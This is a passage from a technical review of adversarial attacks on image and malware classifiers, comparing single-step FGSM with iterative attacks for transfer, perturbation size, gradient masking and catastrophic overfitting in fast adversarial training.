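FGSM fooled the combined surrogates on 55.7% of images and the unseen Inception v3 on 45.7%, a gap of only 10 points. When Dong and colleagues used just one of the same three surrogates, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 33 to 35% of images, so the extra surrogates added 11 to 13 points. They helped I-FGSM much more, raising its success rate on Inception v3 from 27–38% to 72.1%. I-FGSM now beat FGSM on all four targets, by 8 to 26 points, with the same ε and number of steps as before.

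This is the best evidence for overfitting in these experiments, because only the surrogates changed. The signs of a combined gradient may also change less between steps, which would make the perturbation larger, but Dong and colleagues did not measure this for these attacks. Whichever effect is larger, a single step transferred better than plain I-FGSM only when the attack used one surrogate. With several suitable surrogates, taking more steps improved transfer considerably.

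### FGSM against PGD in malware detection

In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (November 2026) reports that FGSM clearly outperformed PGD. The surrogate was a small neural network, and the target was a random forest of 200 decision trees. Both classified Windows programs as malicious or benign from 30 measurements, such as file size and number of sections. The surrogate learned from labels the forest had assigned, so an attacker would need to query the forest first. The experiment tested eight values of ε from 0.01 to 0.20, in units of each measurement's standard deviation, and PGD took ten steps of ε/4.

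FGSM did better than PGD at every ε. Its success rate peaked at 52.9% (ε = 0.15), while PGD's peaked at 45.2% (ε = 0.20). On average, FGSM led by 5.9 points. The paper gives the advantage as 16 percentage points, but 16% is the relative difference. These rates include the 11.8% of programs that the forest misclassified before any attack, which matters most at the smallest ε, where FGSM scored 18.9% and PGD 16.0%. With 1,195 programs in the test set, the 9-point leads at ε = 0.10 and 0.15 are too large to be chance, but they come from a single pair of models.

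The paper attributes FGSM's lead to PGD overfitting the surrogate. But PGD's perturbations were also 21% shorter on average, even though its steps added up to two and a half times ε. Interpolating between the reported results gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. At ε = 0.10, PGD's success rate was 36.2% and FGSM's was 45.4%. PGD's perturbations were about as long as FGSM's would be at ε = 0.078, where FGSM's estimated success rate is near 40%. The shorter perturbations could therefore explain about 6 of the 9 percentage points. By the same method, they explain about half of the lead at ε = 0.15 and none of it at ε = 0.20, where FGSM's success had stopped rising.

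The evidence offered for overfitting is a "transferability score", defined as success on the target divided by success on the surrogate. FGSM's average score was 19% higher than PGD's. But dividing the target's success rate by the score gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at all eight values of ε. That rate should have varied, because ε increased 20-fold and the paper describes success on the surrogate as rising with ε. The scores seem to be the target success rates divided by a constant. If so, FGSM's higher score shows only that it did better on the forest, not that PGD was fitted more closely to the surrogate.

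Another reason for doubt is that the target used decision trees, so longer perturbations could do better simply by crossing more of the trees' thresholds. The same is true of the random forests that Demontis and colleagues attacked. The study did not compare either attack with random changes of the same length. The attacks also changed the 30 measurements directly, without producing a working program that had the new values.

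The paper recommends single-step attacks as the preferred method for large-scale testing of deployed malware detectors. Its result supports including FGSM in such a test, but not leaving out iterative attacks, because the experiment did not include momentum or any of the other methods that make iterative attacks transfer better than FGSM on images.

### Commercial image-recognition services

Single-step attacks also did well against systems whose design the attackers did not know. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For each of two tasks, they altered 200 photographs in 180 ways, varying the surrogate, its training and the attack, and used regression to estimate the effect of each choice.

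On everyday objects, with ResNet surrogates, FGSM raised the services' misclassification rate by 7.3 points relative to a baseline attack, while PGD raised it by 0.3. With VGG surrogates, FGSM raised it by 20.2 points and PGD by 4.8. FGSM also led by a smaller margin in classifying faces as male or female, adding 9.2 points against PGD's 5.6 on women's faces and 7.0 against 4.7 on men's. The single-step version of a targeted attack also did better than the iterative one. One step towards the surrogate's least likely label added 7.8 points on objects, while the iterative version added 0.2.

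Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks which use too much information from the surrogate transfer worse, and that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable part of that information. Their other results support the length of the perturbation as an explanation at least as strongly. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate correlated at more than 0.8 with the perturbation's Euclidean length, but at most 0.41 with its max norm. Several of the attacks are designed to make the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which probably accounts for part of the correlation. But R+FGSM, a variant that takes a random step before the gradient step, did no better than the baseline on objects, even though it uses only one gradient. Its two steps oppose each other at about half the pixels, which shortens the perturbation.

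Mao and colleagues then made perturbations without any gradient. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, and drew a new pattern until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. Many of the gradient-based attacks with the same limit on each pixel had lower success rates. Some of FGSM's lead over PGD on these services may therefore come simply from adding more noise.

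## How perturbation size changes the gap

As ε grows, the gap between white-box and transferred FGSM usually widens at first and narrows later. White-box FGSM stops gaining at a small ε, because by then it has fooled most of the images that one step can fool. The transferred attack keeps gaining past that point, since a larger ε almost always helps it on an ordinary network.

### A simple model

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose two models, a surrogate and a target, classify every image correctly, with margins spread evenly from 0 to 1 on each. FGSM raises the surrogate's loss by ε, in arbitrary units, and the target's loss by 0.4ε, the same ratio as in the earlier four-value example. The attack fools a model when the rise in loss exceeds the margin, so at ε = 0.5 it fools the surrogate on half the images and the target on a fifth.

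| ε | White-box success | Transfer success | Gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 60 points | 40% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 points | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 80% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

The gap peaks at ε = 1, where white-box success reaches 100%. Above that size, only the transferred attack can improve, and the gap closes at ε = 2.5. Tests of this pair of models at ε = 1 and ε = 2 would show gaps of 60 and 20 points, although the gradients match equally well in both tests. A gap of 30 points could come from ε = 0.5 or ε = 1.75. At any given success rate, the transferred attack requires 2.5 times the white-box ε.

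If the surrogate's loss bends downwards, white-box success can level off well below 100%, or even fall, as ε grows. Suppose the step raises the surrogate's loss by ε − 0.4ε², while the target's loss stays linear. White-box success is then 40% at ε = 0.5, 60% at ε = 1 and 40% again at ε = 2, and the transferred attack overtakes it at ε = 1.5. In practice the target's loss would probably bend too, so the transferred attack would overtake at a larger ε or not at all.

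### ImageNet sweeps from 2016 and 2017

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin and colleagues, reports that white-box FGSM produced an error rate of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32. The table shows the paper's error rates at four perturbation sizes for FGSM and for two attacks that push the image towards the label the network considers least likely, one in a single step and the other in many. The networks are Inception v3 models with ordinary training, and they misclassify 22 to 23% of unaltered images. The FGSM row comes from a network tested earlier in its training, which may be why its figures start slightly below 63%.

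| White-box attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Raising ε from 2 to 16 added only 4 points to FGSM's error rate. After correction for errors on clean images, the share of images on which FGSM fooled the network rose from 47% to 52%. Almost all the remaining images were vulnerable, since the many-step attack drove the error above 99% within the same ε limits. FGSM therefore levelled off because a single step could not find the changes that would have worked.

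When ε rose from 8 to 16, the error rate caused by the one-step attack towards the least likely label fell by 2.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues used 50,000 images, so chance can't explain a drop of that size. A second, deeper network showed a similar drop, from 70.0% to 68.4%, and overshooting would produce drops like these.

Transfer success kept rising over the same range. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one copy of Inception v3, the surrogate, and tested the images on another. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the surrogate by less than 1% and the number that fooled both copies by more than 20%. For FGSM at ε = 16, as calculated earlier, those numbers were about 434 and 243 out of 1,000 images. If the percentages come from the same pair of networks, doubling ε added at most about 4 images that fooled the surrogate and at least 40 that fooled both. They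 concluded that an attacker without access to the target model has an incentive to choose a larger ε.

In the same experiments, white-box FGSM at ε = 2 fooled 47% of correctly classified images, while FGSM transferred between two networks of the same design fooled only about 39% at ε = 16. As a rough estimate, the transfer attack would need more than eight times the ε to match the white-box success rate on these networks.

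Dong and colleagues tested a wider range, with ε from 1 to 40, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. White-box FGSM became less successful at large ε, which they attributed to the loss not being close to linear over such a long step. On ResNet-152, the success of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM grew roughly in proportion to ε, as the simple model predicts before success saturates.

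At ε = 16, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images and ResNet-152 on 25.3%. Both networks classified every unaltered image correctly, so the success rate on ResNet-152 starts at zero. If it rose linearly with ε, it would be about 13% at ε = 8 and 63% at ε = 40. If white-box success on Inception v3 were still 72% at ε = 40, the gap would shrink from 47 points to about 9. These are projections from one measured point, but they show how much a linear rise on the target can narrow the gap once white-box success stops rising.

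The two iterative attacks reached 100% success on Inception v3 at a small ε, so any further gain on ResNet-152 narrowed the gap by the same amount. The gap narrowed fastest for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues kept the step size at 1 and added steps as ε grew, so the results for these attacks combine the effects of a larger perturbation limit and more steps.

### Sweeps from 2026

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) computed FGSM attacks of two sizes on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, then tested them on other classifiers. Instead of the image itself, these classifiers received only its HOG features, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each part of the image. The table gives their accuracy with one choice of HOG settings.

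| Target | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Linear SVM | 41–42% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |

In tests by Hsain and colleagues, raising ε from 0 to 4 lowered the kernel SVM's accuracy by 43 points, and raising it from 4 to 8 lowered it by another 18. The second increase also did less damage than the first on the other three classifiers. These results conflict with their claim that doubling ε does disproportionately more damage, with no sign of saturation. At ε = 8, all four classifiers were within 8 points of the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten labels, so little accuracy remained to lose. The tests used altered copies of the images the classifiers were trained on, and accuracy on new images could respond differently.

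The white-box results cover only one perturbation size, apparently ε = 4. At that size, FGSM cut the accuracy of the surrogate, a VGG16, from 98% to about 18%. On the same images, the accuracy of an AlexNet, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90% to about 77%. A larger ε could therefore have lowered the VGG16's accuracy by at most about 18 more points, but the AlexNet's by up to about 77.

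FGSM's advantage over PGD also depended on ε. On the decision tree, it grew from 2.6 points at ε = 4 to 5.1 at ε = 8, and on the nearest-neighbour classifier from 6.6 to 12.0. On the kernel SVM, it stayed near 12. Transferred FGSM can stop improving at large perturbation sizes, as it did in the malware experiment of *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*.

In the medical study by Curl and colleagues, attack success barely changed between ε = 2 and ε = 32. On convolutional networks, the average success rate over seven attacks stayed between 93.1 and 94.1% in white-box tests and between 75.5 and 79.0% on transfer. These figures are poor evidence of how ε affects the gap, because the white-box rate was near its maximum from the smallest size tested and the networks were probably guessing.

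A 300-step targeted attack on three commercial multimodal models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) was far more sensitive to ε. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* reports average success rates of 4.0% at ε = 4, 28.3% at ε = 8, 60.0% at ε = 16 and 80.0% at ε = 32.

Some targets resist transferred attacks even at a very large ε. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the robustness of adversarially trained models to black-box attacks did not collapse when ε was raised significantly. At extremely large ε, only TREMBA, which also queries the target, succeeded more than 30% of the time. The simple model can produce this pattern if the target has wide margins and the step loses most of its effect in transfer. If the target's margins range from 0 to 3 and the retention is 0.05, the transferred attack succeeds only 3% of the time at ε = 2, while the white-box attack on the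 ordinary surrogate succeeds every time.

### Measuring the gap without a fixed ε

A gap in success rates can change severalfold while the effect behind it hardly changes. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), a face-privacy study, shows this for attacks that alter a photograph so that a face-recognition model no longer matches it to the original. Most earlier studies shrank the whole photograph before giving it to the model, whereas deployed systems find the face, align it to a template and crop it. The study prepared the same altered photographs both ways and compared the results.

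The attack was MI-FGSM with 50 steps, computed on three recognition models and tested on a fourth. It succeeded when the cosine similarity between the altered and original photographs fell below the model's match threshold. The last column shows how much more similar the two photographs remained when the system aligned the face.

| ε | Success with whole photographs | Points lost with aligned faces | Difference in similarity |
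|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | 0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 | 0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | 0.028 |

Across perturbation sizes, the loss in success varied by a factor of 8.2, while the difference in similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34. At ε = 8 the attack almost never worked, so its success could not fall much. At ε = 32 it had pushed most photographs so far past the threshold that a small difference in similarity did not change the outcome. At the sizes in between, many photographs lay close to the threshold, so a similar difference changed the outcome for many of them. As a share of the original success, the loss fell steadily from 82% at ε = 8 to 5% at ε = 32.

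Interpolating between the rows gives a steadier measure. With aligned faces, the attacker would need an ε of about 14 to match the success at 12 with whole photographs (roughly 16% higher), about 20 to match 16 (roughly 26% higher), and about 27 to match 21 (roughly 30% higher).

The comparison with FGSM holds only for the arithmetic. The attack was iterative, and both ways of preparing the photographs involve transfer to an unseen model, so neither result is a white-box success rate. A stable difference in similarity here does not show that the mismatch between two classifiers' gradients weakens an attack equally at every ε. The results also show that margins need not be evenly spread, since success rose by 59 points between ε = 12 and ε = 21 but by only 3 between ε = 26 and ε = 32.

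In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon take the perturbation's direction from the surrogate and search along it for the shortest change that fools the target, rather than fixing ε. They then plot the share of images fooled against distortion, defined as the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. FGSM at ε = 16 has a distortion of almost 16 on this scale.

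The best white-box attack for each image needed a distortion of 0.19 to fool CoatLite, a small image network, on half the images. An attack that used 2,000 queries and no gradients needed 9.7. An attacker who transferred perturbations from a randomly chosen surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack.

Maho and colleagues combine these comparisons in a single score:

T = (average query distortion − average transfer distortion) / (average query distortion − average white-box distortion)

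A score of 1 means that the transferred attack needs no more distortion than the white-box attack, and 0 means that it needs as much as the query attack. If the average distortion were 10 for the query attack, 6 for the transferred attack and 0.5 for the white-box attack, the score would be (10 − 6)/(10 − 0.5), or 0.42. Across 48 ImageNet models, the average score was below zero, excluding surrogates with designs similar to the target's. The best single surrogate for a target scored above zero but below 0.5.

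This method avoids saturation and stops an attack from looking strong only because a robust surrogate required a large perturbation. But it needs a few queries to find the right distance, so it measures how useful the surrogate's direction is rather than what an attacker without queries would achieve. These tests also used iterative attacks designed for transfer, so the scores do not apply directly to FGSM.

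### Visibility and distortion

An attacker could often narrow the gap by raising ε, but the changes to the image eventually become visible. Curl and colleagues call ε = 2 near-imperceptible and ε = 32 clearly visible, while Hsain and colleagues call ε = 8 slightly perceptible. The paper on multimodal models describes 32 as far above the range researchers usually treat as imperceptible, so its 80% success rate is hard to compare with the rates of attacks meant to go unnoticed. A 2017 competition that Dong and colleagues won set ε between 4 and 16.

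*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers have since moved from ε = 16 to 8 and even 4, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16. This change should widen the reported gaps for iterative attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, the many-step white-box attack still produced a 94.5% error rate at ε = 4, whereas transferred attacks usually lose much of their success when ε is that small.

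Hsain and colleagues claim that the changes are hard to see, citing a cosine similarity of about 0.83 between original and altered images at ε = 8. But if a typical pixel value is around 130 and no value moves by more than the stated limit of 8, the cosine has to be at least 0.998. A cosine of 0.83 would require typical changes of more than 70. Changes that large are unlikely because the AlexNet lost only 13 points of accuracy, so the similarity probably comes from processed data rather than raw pixels.

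Two attacks with the same ε can also distort an image by different amounts. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

A higher PSNR means less distortion. When FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, PSNR is about 42 decibels at ε = 2, 30 at ε = 8, 24 at ε = 16 and 18 at ε = 32. An iterative attack whose steps partly cancel might change values by only 10.4 on average at ε = 16, which gives about 28 decibels. FGSM therefore distorts the image more than such an attack at equal ε. This matters because Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that the transfer success of I-FGSM closely tracks the Euclidean length of its perturbation.

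Matching the Euclidean length instead creates another imbalance. Moving each of N values by ε gives a length of ε√N. Dong and colleagues used 16√N as the limit for a one-step attack that moves each value in proportion to its gradient, which allows some values to change by much more than 16. They computed the attack on six networks together and tested it on a seventh trained to resist attacks, repeating this with three different networks as the seventh. FGSM at ε = 16 succeeded on these targets 6.4–15.4% of the time, while the proportional step succeeded 32.4–37.5% of the time. Success on the six combined networks also rose, from 33–36% to 51–54%, so the gap narrowed from 18–30 points to 14–22.

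Where the changes are placed also matters. In one experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues, spreading a limit of 16 evenly over the photograph gave a 60.1% success rate with whole photographs. Concentrating the changes on the face, with the same average limit but a peak of 32, raised the rate to 92.9%.

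## Models trained on single-step attacks, where the gap can reverse

If a network has been trained to resist single-step attacks, another model's gradient can be more effective for attacking it than its own. This happens when, after training, the network's gradient at the original image poorly predicts which changes would fool it.

Kurakin and colleagues trained such a network in 2016, an Inception v3 for ImageNet. In each batch of 32 training images, they replaced 16 with versions altered by the one-step attack towards the least likely label, computed using the network's current weights. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to attacks of that size.

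Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. Under the iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, barely better than the 0.7% of an ordinarily trained network. Under I-FGSM, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network (23.2% against 25.9%). Kurakin and colleagues still expected some protection against attackers without access to the model, because the iterative attacks that defeated the network transferred poorly.

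### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 86 to 89% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76.6% of unaltered ones. They called this effect label leaking. At ε = 8, where accuracy was 88.7%, the attack must have corrected at least half of the network's mistakes on unaltered images.

The true label enters the perturbation through p − y, the part of the gradient that compares the network's probabilities with the correct label. Suppose a network with two labels gives a photograph a 60% probability of "wolf" and 40% of "husky". If the animal is a husky, p − y is 0.6 for "wolf" and −0.6 for "husky". If it is a wolf, the values are −0.4 and 0.4. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the two perturbations are exact opposites, and the true label determines which one the image receives. A network that learns to recognise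 the two patterns can infer the label from the perturbation without identifying the animal.

If the attacker uses the network's predicted label instead, the perturbation doesn't depend on which animal the photograph actually shows, so it adds no information about the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues found no leaking with the least likely label, which also comes from the network's output. They also found none with iterative attacks, presumably because those perturbations are harder to predict.

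Avoiding the true label does not by itself make an attack good for training. In a comparison of training methods, a network trained on predicted-label FGSM had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, little better than the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training. A network trained on attacks aimed at the least likely label had 72.2%. Label leaking also cannot explain the drop from 73.9% to 1.5%, because the network in that experiment was trained on attacks aimed at the least likely label.

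### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested the same Inception v3 with perturbations made on other networks. They also trained an Inception-ResNet v2 in the same way. The table gives error rates under the one-step attack that targets the least likely label, at ε = 16.

| Tested network | No attack | Attack from its own gradient | Attack from other ordinary networks |
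|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 42.1–43.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 35.2–36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 30.3–31.0% |

The white-box attack fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on about 6% of the images it normally classified correctly, and the best transferred attack fooled it on about 18%. For the Inception-ResNet, the figures were about 2% and 14%.

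The gap also reverses when the surrogate stays the same and the target changes. Images made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 produced a 26.6% error rate on that network but 36.4% on the ordinary Inception v3, although both have the same clean error. Images made on other ordinary networks were stronger, with error rates of at least 42.1% on the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training therefore made the network's gradient less useful for attacking any model, and also made the network itself harder to fool with that gradient.

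Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the training objective. Single-step adversarial training minimises

L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

averaged over the training images, with a different label in the gradient when the attack aims at the least likely one. The network can lower this value by becoming robust throughout the permitted range. It can also do so by changing its gradient until the single step lands somewhere harmless, while damaging changes remain elsewhere within the limit. The second outcome is gradient masking.

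Several measurements on Inception v3 support this account. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary copy of the network, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length grew rather than shrank, from 0.10 to 0.17.

Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images along two directions, the network's own signed gradient and that of another Inception network. The loss curved sharply near the original image, and its slope there gave little indication of where the loss was high farther away.

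If the misleading slope is confined to a small area, an attacker can escape it with a random step before computing the gradient. R+FGSM does this:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y))

Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss by 0.1 per unit, except within 2 units of its original value, where raising it lowers the loss by 0.1 per unit. The gradient at the original image is −0.1, so FGSM with ε = 16 lowers the pixel by 16, and the loss falls by 1.2. With α = 8, the random step first moves the pixel up or down by 8, to a point where the gradient is +0.1. The second step raises it by 8. The pixel finishes either 16 above its original value, where the loss is 1.2 higher, or back where it started. The loss rises by 0.6 on average, and the attacker still computes only one gradient.

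Adding a random step before the least-likely-label attack raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. A random step contains no information about the network, and it shortens the final perturbation, so if the network had been robust within the limit, this attack should have done no better than the original. It also beat an attack with two gradient steps, which produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the network's gradient at the original image. On the ordinary Inception v3, the random step helped less, raising the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, and two gradient steps did better still.

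Single-step training does not always produce the reversal. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, Tramèr and colleagues trained one convolutional network on FGSM images with and without input dropout, which randomly blanks out some pixels during training. Without dropout, the network's error rate was 4.3% under white-box FGSM and 9.1 to 17.9% under transferred FGSM. With dropout, it was 11.6% under white-box FGSM and at most 8.9% under transferred FGSM, so the white-box attack was stronger, as is usual. Dropout gave little benefit to the three other designs they tried.

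### Training on perturbations from other models

The network can mask its gradient because its own weights determine the attacks it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training reduces that influence by taking some of the perturbations from other pre-trained, fixed networks. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues switched the source of the perturbations between the network in training and two or three fixed ones. They then tested the trained networks against attacks generated on other models not used in training. The table gives error rates at ε = 16, with the worst of 20 transferred attacks in the last column.

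| Network and training | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, own perturbations only | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks added | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks added | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, own perturbations only | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks added | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Transferred attacks became less effective, and the reversal shrank or disappeared. The higher white-box error arises partly because the gradient better indicates how to increase the loss. On the Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks, the one-step attack reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, nearly the same as on an ordinary copy. Models trained with fixed networks also saw fewer of their own perturbations during training, which would raise the white-box error too.

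The defence did not extend to stronger white-box attacks. Iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step produced error rates similar to those on the original adversarially trained network. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) likewise describes ensemble training as improving robustness to transferred attacks but leaving networks vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

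The Inception-ResNet initially held up well against transferred attacks, finishing first of 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition with an average accuracy of 95.3% on an easy set of images. Its developers then released it, which gave attackers access to its gradients, and most of the leading teams built their final defences on it. One of these defences, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The overall winner, which used a denoising method, fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

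Better transfer attacks then showed the limits of this defence. Dong and colleagues used six surrogate models to attack three networks defended this way. A single step proportional to the gradient, with a looser limit on how much each pixel could change, fooled them about a third of the time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also make a model robust and then destroy that robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). It happened to the ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on FGSM images. The network's gradients lost their alignment within a single pass, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while its accuracy under FGSM roughly doubled from 43.5%. A developer who monitored only FGSM would have concluded that the network had suddenly become much more robust.

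Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point within the limit could prevent the collapse. At ε = 8, a network trained with FGSM from the original image had 0% accuracy under PGD. Training from a random start raised this to 44.0%, or 46.1% with a step of 10, but the collapse returned with a step of 16. They suggested that a random start helps because it trains the network on perturbations of every size up to ε, whereas plain FGSM uses only perturbations of exactly ε.

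Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD perturbations with every pixel pushed to the full +8 or −8. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training, so it did not need to meet intermediate changes. They proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With a step of α, the typical change per pixel is

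√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

which is about 7.1 for ε = 8 and α = 10. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%) when training stopped before any collapse. With the full step of 8, it reached 36.4%.

A shorter step keeps the linear approximation accurate for longer but only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts worked up to ε = 9 and left no robustness at ε = 10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used no random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and remained robust overall, which is further evidence that randomness is not essential.

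Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8, with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at 2, so the loss rose and then fell again along the direction used in training. They call this epsilon overfitting and recommend varying the step length. Varying it is probably not enough on its own, because Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random for every image and their Inception v3 still showed gradient masking.

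The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine similarity between gradients at nearby points from 0.08 to 0.71.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that triggers a particular answer. This fits the observation by Teymourian and colleagues that FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse, as it can with label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, but this finding does not explain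 why the network loses them.

### Remedies

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

where η is random noise of up to ε per pixel. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it discourages the sharp bends that make a single step fail. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. Vivek and Babu instead penalise differences between the network's outputs on FGSM and I-FGSM images.

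*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training schedule at ε = 8. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these methods and for a later one from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
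|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| NuAT (penalises changes in output) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

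The best single-step methods now match PGD training with roughly half the compute or less. But NuAT, which did well on CIFAR-10, failed on the two harder datasets, and training with a random start gave CIFAR-10 results with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Pan and Yao tested the best network saved during training rather than the last one, so plain FGSM may still have collapsed despite its 37.3%.

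Pan also tracked the collapse of an FGSM-trained network in finer detail and found that robustness dropped over about 75 batches, a small part of one pass through the data. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Teymourian and colleagues detect a similar warning with almost no extra computation by comparing two gradients that single-step training already computes. After the collapse, even a three-step attack gave misleading results, with accuracy under it rising to 86% while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

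A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan's method therefore checks accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack after each pass and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without this penalty the average itself drifts, so resetting did not rescue plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs without the reset collapsed, while none of the four runs with it did. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%. In one failed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the images used for the check while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would not have triggered a reset.

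## When a single-step attack is a useful baseline

Single-step attacks take little compute, so researchers use them to catch mistakes in an evaluation and to generate training examples. Training on these examples can produce robust models if developers test them with stronger attacks. Researchers also use single-step attacks to estimate a model's worst-case robustness and the risk from transfer attacks, but FGSM is a poor measure of worst-case robustness, and better attacks have replaced it for estimating transfer risk.

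### Worst-case robustness

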